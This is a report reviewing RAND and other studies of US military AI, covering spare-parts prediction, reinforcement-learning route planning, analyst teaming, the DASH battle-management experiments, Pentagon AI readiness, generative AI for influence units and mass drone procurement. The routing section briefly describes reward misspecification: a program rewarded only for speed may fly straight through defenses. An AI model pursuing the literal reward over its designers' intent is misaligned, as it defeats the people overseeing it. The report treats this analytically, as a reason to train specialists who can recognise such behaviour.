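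Staff had to extract the records by hand through nested menus and then clean them, a process that is manageable for a trial on one aircraft but hardly for a whole fleet. The team also advised against using AI to decide which depot should send which part to which base, because splitting the failures among so many places would leave too few in each for a model to learn from.

Cleaning the data cannot make up for the lack of records from a future war. In combat, aircraft may fly more often and take damage not seen in training, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether kits based on peacetime records would be adequate. Their models also could not estimate very rare failures. For parts that seldom fail, they suggest biasing the model toward too many spares or having it predict the time until a part fails. They note that regular retraining would help once a war had started, though the first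 kits would already have gone out by then.

### Routes through air defenses

In the fifth volume, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) studied a more game-like task, finding a route for a group of aircraft through enemy air defenses. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation, receives rewards for good results, and gradually comes to favor the actions that bring larger rewards. They compared it with standard optimization in RAND's modeling software.

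Reinforcement learning typically produced worse routes than optimization, which did not surprise Scholl and colleagues because optimization is designed for this kind of well-defined problem. But an optimizer solves the problem as it stood at the start, and its answer may no longer apply if a new missile battery appears. A program trained with reinforcement learning has done most of its computing in advance, so it can suggest a new route in seconds instead of minutes.

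The authors recommend using this speed for uncrewed aircraft, with operators reviewing the routes. The program would propose an immediate response, and people would use the time gained to prepare a better plan by their usual methods. This makes sense when the danger is some minutes away. But if a drone has only seconds to turn, the review could use up all the time the program saved, and the Air Force would have to choose between speed and review. Letting software reroute a drone around a missile battery is at least less serious than letting it authorize an attack.

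A program also learns what its designers reward, which may differ from what they want. If they reward it only for reaching the target quickly, it may fly straight through defenses that a pilot would go around. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, an earlier RAND study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), found that the choice of reward could change a program's behavior drastically and often unexpectedly. It also noted that a simple simulation runs fast enough for plenty of practice but may teach lessons that fail in the real world. Scholl and colleagues therefore want the Air Force to train AI specialists who know mission planning well enough to recognize bad behavior.

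### Working alongside the software

All these studies leave part of the job to people, as does official doctrine. The U.S. Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* describes human-machine teaming as critical. RAND's *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a PAF study by Kristin Warren and colleagues, examines what such teaming would require of intelligence analysts.

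Their main advice is that analysts should learn to anticipate how a system will fail. For example, an analyst who knows that a program learned to recognize vehicles from pictures of deserts has reason to doubt it when it finds nothing in a forest. This is more useful than a general warning to be careful because it tells the analyst when to check. It also requires a record of where the training data came from, and Warren and colleagues recommend building datasets with that documentation. They see a continuing role for expert systems, an older form of AI that applies rules written by people. Analysts can read these rules, which makes errors easier to foresee.

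Warren and colleagues also warn of tool fatigue, the weariness that comes from having to keep learning new software. They suggest choosing fewer tools and favoring those that fit the way analysts already work. They also worry that analysts will lose skills they no longer practice. This would make it harder to follow the advice about anticipating errors, since people who rarely interpret images themselves will find it harder to notice when a program has misread one. The researchers propose practice datasets to maintain those skills. Their risk assessment used an imagined AI system, so it can identify likely problems but can't show how fast analysts' skills would fade.

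The Air Force has since run a series of experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which people and software work on the same problems. In the second, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about as accurately as people did, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports a general's comment that the software was roughly 400 times faster but some of its plans were not viable.

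The third experiment went better. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The officer in charge said the team saw no hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning software made subtle errors.

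These results are impressive, even though they compare the best machine with typical human performance. But six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each, and a commander who spent ten seconds reading each plan would need 50 minutes to get through them. In practice, the commander would need software to narrow the list, and would then be choosing only from what it had selected. A viable plan may also be poor, or easy for an enemy to predict.

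China's military faces similar questions about pairing crewed aircraft with drones. Mei studied these questions for PAF in *The People's Liberation Army's Approach to Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, using publicly available information. RAND intended the work to inform the U.S. Air Force's planning and investment in technology. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, China concentrates on software and algorithms, and the United States on advanced autonomy. These categories overlap, since autonomy is largely software.

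Chinese ambitions seem to be well ahead of practice. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, an Air Force research center, reported in *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming* that China wants to move from a force of people supported by uncrewed systems to one centered on the uncrewed systems. But the institute judged that neither swarms nor crewed-uncrewed teams had been fully realized, according to FlightGlobal, and that China was more likely to use swarms than teams in a war fought soon. The institute drew on Chinese academic papers, which are good evidence of what Chinese specialists want but much weaker evidence of what a Chinese pilot and a drone could do together in combat.

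### Which limits remain in late 2026

Walsh and colleagues rated ten AI systems, none of which was a large language model. These models now power AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with software tools. The ratings are therefore out of date, although the account of military planning is much less so. Agents have weakened the tradeoff between software that learns and software that needs little data, because a model with broad training can often take on a new task from a few examples. The third DASH experiment suggests that producing workable plans quickly is no longer the main obstacle.

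Agents should also help with the tasks that delayed the 2024 studies. Zhang and colleagues needed a way to extract and clean maintenance records, and Scholl and colleagues needed to connect a simulator to AI software written in another programming language. Coding agents are good at both. They still need permission to access the databases, and someone who knows aircraft maintenance must interpret ambiguous records.

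Assurance has improved less than capability. A language model can explain a plan in clear English, but the explanation may not match how it arrived at the plan, so an officer who finds it convincing may still not know whether the plan is sound. Testing helps if the problems resemble those the model would face in war.

The gaps in the data are harder to close. An agent can retrain a malware detector every night, but not on an attack that nobody has seen. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, warns that detectors may miss more attacks over time unless their operators watch for drift. The air campaign against Iran this year presumably produced new records of how parts fail in combat, but wear on aircraft there may be a poor guide to wear in a Pacific war.

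Other difficulties come from having an opponent. Better software does not make a hidden launcher visible or settle what a government hopes to achieve by fighting. If AI agents help the enemy change its malware, decoys and jamming faster, American models will go out of date sooner.

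## Whether the Pentagon is ready to use AI and drones

A military that must often replace its AI models needs people who can build them, data to train them on, and a way to buy and test software repeatedly. In an NDRI study, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) assessed whether the Pentagon had these and judged it "significantly challenged across all dimensions" they examined.

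Congress had made the Pentagon's own senior AI official responsible for the study. In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), asked NDRI to do it. The JAIC was both the sponsor and one of the main subjects, so Congress's involvement is a weaker guarantee of independence than it first seems. The researchers did meet the congressional staff who had drafted the law. The staff wanted an independent look at whether the Pentagon could build and buy AI, not a comparison with other countries. On the sponsor's guidance, the researchers left out ethical principles, which an advisory board was already drafting.

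### How the researchers reached their verdict

The team held 59 interview sessions at the Pentagon and nine elsewhere in the federal government. It held another 34 interviews at universities and companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. It also went to hospitals, which, like the Pentagon, rely on a patchwork of computer systems from different contractors. Six case studies covered the military's earlier experience with new technology, including drones and software. A review of the Pentagon's AI spending is in a nonpublic annex.

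The researchers sorted what they learned into six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main problems in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Strategy, budgets and authority | The AI strategy had no baselines or measures of progress, and the JAIC could not direct other offices' projects |
| Advancement | Research, prototypes and testing | Nobody had a reliable way to verify AI for safety-critical uses |
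| Adoption | Buying, fielding and maintaining systems | Developers and users rarely talked, and it was unclear whether the buying rules suited AI |
| Innovation | New ideas from inside and outside | Research projects were short, and startups struggled with long, complex contracting |
| Data | Collection, sharing and computing | Offices discarded data, guarded them or stored them in incompatible systems |
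| Talent | Hiring, tracking and keeping staff | The Pentagon had no job classification for AI workers |

The most concrete evidence concerns data. An Army database might record the number of tanks at a base without specifying whether that meant working tanks, tanks assigned to one unit, or every tank on the site. Some staff resisted sharing their data because controlling it gave them influence or let them avoid oversight. Leaders sometimes got different values for the same figure from different systems, which made them less willing to trust any of the systems. Project Maven and the JAIC's maintenance project both reported poor or missing data as a main barrier, and PAF had the same problem years later with the A-10's maintenance records.

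The researchers looked at how much weight each service gave its AI office. A captain, a fairly junior officer, was co-leading the Air Force's AI team, and they took this as a sign that the service was not seriously trying to centralize. The Army and Air Force had published very different AI strategies, with the Army concentrating on uses in combat and the Air Force on data and infrastructure.

The verdict is a judgment, since Tarraf and colleagues did not score the six dimensions or define how bad "challenged" was. They criticized the Pentagon for having no baselines but published none themselves, so nobody can measure progress since 2019 against their work. They also acknowledged that access to interviewees may have biased the sample. They assumed that the Pentagon should spread AI widely, a premise they took from the law and an advisory board. The study is good evidence about what was hindering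 that spread, but it cannot show that removing every obstacle would be wise.

### How soon each kind of AI would arrive

Tarraf and colleagues divided military AI into three overlapping groups. Enterprise AI does office work, such as managing health records. Mission-support AI helps people with military tasks, such as searching drone video. Operational AI is built into weapons and has to work against an enemy and at a fast pace, with serious consequences if it fails. In a later summary, RAND estimated that with steady investment from 2019, enterprise AI could be in wide use within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten, and most operational AI in more than ten.

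One reason for the longer waits was that companies design software for different goals. The researchers cite testimony to Congress that commercial search favors precision over recall. For a program looking for missile launchers in satellite images, the two measures are:

precision = launchers correctly flagged / all objects flagged

recall = launchers correctly flagged / all launchers present

Suppose an area contains 100 launchers. One program flags 60 objects, and 57 of them are launchers, for a precision of 95% and a recall of 57%. Another flags 300 objects, and 90 of them are launchers, for a precision of 30% and a recall of 90%. An analyst would usually prefer the second program, because people can discard false alarms but cannot examine launchers the software missed. But this only works if someone checks the results, since seven in ten targets would be wrong if staff passed them straight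 to a strike team.

The forecast for enterprise AI was about a year too optimistic. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million personnel. The technology also differs from what the researchers expected. They described the deep-learning programs of 2019 as "artisanal", made by hand for one task and hard to reuse, whereas a single language model can now do many kinds of office work. Mission-support AI is roughly on schedule, given Maven's role in this year's strikes on Iran.

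### What became of the recommendations

The study's first recommendation was to match the JAIC's powers to its job. Officials expected the services to coordinate any AI project costing more than $15 million a year with the JAIC, but the center could not redirect the money or stop a project. Its initial funding was $93 million, and the request for fiscal year 2020 was $268 million, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*. Tarraf and colleagues did not judge whether that was enough. They were more concerned that the center had no long-term budget commitment or five-year plan.

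They offered two ways to strengthen the JAIC. Congress could give it authority over the services' AI budgets and staff. Or the Pentagon could leave that authority with the services, strengthen each service's own AI office, and bring the offices together in a council under the JAIC's director. The director would then take disputes to the deputy secretary, who could give orders to everyone.

The Pentagon and Congress partly centralized control of military AI. The defense act for fiscal year 2021 had the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) report to the deputy secretary of defense and gave the center its own contracting power. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC with the chief data officer's staff and other digital teams to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). This put data and AI under one leader, but the services kept their own AI budgets.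 In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its research and engineering chief, so the office no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary.

Progress on data has been slow. The study recommended that the Pentagon collect and share more data and release some datasets to outside researchers. In 2021 the deputy secretary ordered offices to share their data and list them in common catalogs. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told officials to enforce those orders, which suggests that many offices had not complied.

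Current policy differs from the study's advice most on testing. Tarraf and colleagues wanted every AI project to set aside money for testing and the Pentagon to help develop the science behind it. Mathematical proofs of safety rarely work for large systems, and simulations can leave out important features of the real world. Some companies instead watch a system while it runs. The researchers note that this requires staff to notice a fault early, survive its consequences and be able to switch the system off, which may be impossible in combat.

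In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its former size. The 2026 strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove. According to the study, however, nobody knew how to establish that an AI system was safe. Removing test paperwork, some of which is surely redundant, does not supply a method. NSRD has worked on the related problem of security. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to the risks at each stage of a system's life. The guide is general, so military developers would still have to add the threats they expect in war.

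The researchers recommended "permeability" in staffing, meaning that experts should be able to move between industry, the reserves and government without damaging their careers. The Army tried a version of this in June 2025, when it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the reserve. One was Palantir's chief technology officer, so the arrangement brings conflicts of interest as well as expertise. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not completed the more basic task of defining its AI workforce.

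*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer, names eight barriers. They include culture, bureaucracy, industry and testing, all of which the 2019 study covered. The paper also has separate headings for politics and oversight.

### Generative AI for influence activities

In July 2025 RAND published a study of many of the same problems in military units that conduct influence activities. These are deliberate attempts to affect what people think, feel or do, such as messages aimed at foreign audiences. Working in NSRD, William Marcellino and four colleagues studied how the Pentagon should buy generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video, for these units. The Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, a Pentagon office that develops equipment for unconventional warfare, sponsored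 the study, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025).

The team interviewed 18 experts and held a workshop with 24 people from military influence organizations, as described in the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI* (2025). The researchers concluded that these units needed generative AI but that investment was low and nobody was coordinating it. The research summary, RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), compares four ways the units were buying it:

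- The Pentagon's software process lets developers improve a product in stages, but it is still slow and needs a management staff.
- "Other transaction" agreements avoid many contracting rules and attract new companies. They are less transparent, and units can find it hard to turn them into permanent programs.
- Partnerships bring in outside experts, who may want different things or demand too many rights over the data.
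- Operating funds let a unit buy a commercial tool quickly, but several units may buy the same thing, often on contracts they must renew every year.

The researchers recommend deciding whether to buy a tool centrally or locally based on how specialized it is and how many people will use it. They say the CDAO or another central office should buy tools with broad uses, such as ChatGPT, while a single unit should buy something like Ghost Machine, an Army tool for deceiving and influencing enemy soldiers. They also recommend more training, formal statements of what the units need, and rules for using AI-generated material.

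The evidence for the findings about purchasing is stronger than the evidence for the claim that generative AI can "dramatically improve" influence work. People in influence units know how long a contract takes, but they are less reliable on whether AI-written messages would change anyone's behavior, and they have an interest in getting new tools. The researchers did not test any messages on an audience.

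In passages The Sociable quotes from the full report, the authors warn that AI could increase the damage from a bad decision, for example by reaching the wrong audience, harming civilians or undermining American credibility. They also note that it is getting harder to avoid affecting people in the United States. But their recommendations leave officials to set the limits, including whether to allow fake videos of foreign leaders, which most respondents to PAF's survey rejected. A month after the study came out, The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reported that Special Operations Command wanted AI that could "suppress dissenting arguments" abroad. Nothing connects that request to RAND's work, but it suggests that rules on use are at least as urgent as faster contracts.

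### Whether a central office would slow things down

Both studies recommend more direction from senior leaders. One objection is that another headquarters office means more meetings and approvals, and an officer who needs a translation tool this month may not want to wait for a department-wide plan.

Tarraf and colleagues argue that without central direction the Pentagon would get many small AI projects and little change overall. Several companies told them that spreading AI required strong central leadership, and one interviewee thought that decentralizing too early would probably have done harm. For example, no single unit can fix incompatible data, and each has little reason to try. The researchers expected the central office to be temporary. It could close once AI was in use throughout the organization, which they thought would take ten years or more.

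The evidence from companies is limited, because a chief executive can overrule a division more easily than the Pentagon's leaders can overrule the Navy. Tarraf and colleagues recognize this and compare the Pentagon to a conglomerate. They also point out that Congress had just moved much of the authority over weapons buying back to the services. Their own case study of Big Safari, an Air Force program that quickly adapts aircraft for special missions, shows the value of a small, independent team.

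RAND's later rule for dividing purchases seems the better answer. A central office should handle what everyone has to share, such as data standards, test methods and common software, and units should be free to buy specialized tools. Requiring central approval for every purchase would cause the delay that critics fear. Tarraf and colleagues would accept a similar arrangement as a fallback, with the JAIC setting standards and spreading good practice, though they expected slower progress from it.

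### Cheap drones in large numbers

Drones test the Pentagon's ability to buy quickly on a much larger scale. In April 2026, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues) drew together RAND's research on the subject. RAND lists the paper among NSRD's publications but names no sponsor in the catalog entry. James Ryseff, a coauthor, had also worked on the 2019 assessment.

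The paper argues that technology now allows armies to fight with large numbers of "attritable" drones, meaning drones cheap enough to lose. Each would do its part of the job for a small fraction of the cost of today's specialized military systems. The paper argues that such drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. It calls for coordinated changes in doctrine, organization, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy, along with a more agile culture, to make this possible.

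The Pentagon had already tried to move faster. In 2023 it launched Replicator, which aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Replicator had reportedly delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. By then, Hegseth had issued an order on "drone dominance" that let colonels and Navy captains buy small drones themselves and treated the drones more like ammunition than aircraft.

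The Drone Dominance program followed in December 2025, with a budget of about $1 billion for four rounds of competition over two years. The Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 drones from 12 companies in the first round, at $5,000 each. By the last round, it wanted 150,000 from five companies, at $2,300 each. The program fits Osburg and colleagues' case for low prices and large numbers, and repeated rounds give the Pentagon a chance to drop designs that fail. But it mainly addresses equipment, only one of the eight areas the authors want to change together. Units also need trained operators, places to practice and people who can repair or reprogram the drones.

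Production is another constraint. The Pentagon had worried for years that demand for uncrewed systems would strain American manufacturers. *Characterizing the Uncrewed Systems Industrial Base* (Wilson, Pint and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study, examined that risk at the Pentagon's request. In late July 2026 the Drone Dominance program issued guidance requiring American parts. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), a foreign-policy group, accepts that a wholly domestic supply chain reduces the risk from adversaries but considers it too restrictive, and would rather replace Chinese components with allies' technology. The group has a point, because the program depends on prices falling by more than half while manufacturers find new suppliers.

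Money is less of a problem than it was for the JAIC. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). In total, it requested nearly $74 billion for drones and defenses against them. Hegseth told Congress in April that the Pentagon would soon announce a command for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon has also changed its buying rules, replacing the officials who ran weapons programs and abolishing its old process for approving requirements. The Cipher Brief's *The Drone War’s Real Problem Isn’t Technology — It’s Speed* (2026), an opinion article by a veteran of the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, calls this the most ambitious reform of its kind in 60 years but says speed is still the main problem.

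A larger budget could make weak testing more dangerous. Autonomy helps cheap drones keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and it allows a few operators to direct many of them. It also means a single software fault could affect thousands of drones at once. If the Pentagon buys a new model every few months, testers will have to examine each one quickly, and Hegseth has shrunk the office that oversees their work.

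Defense against drones has received less attention than attack. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that the Pentagon had invested in counter-drone systems for nearly a decade, but without enough scale or urgency. The Vandenberg Coalition notes that US forces have used Patriot interceptors costing more than $3 million each against Iranian drones. It credits interceptors costing $3,000 to $5,000 with downing 70% of the Iranian-designed Shahed drones.
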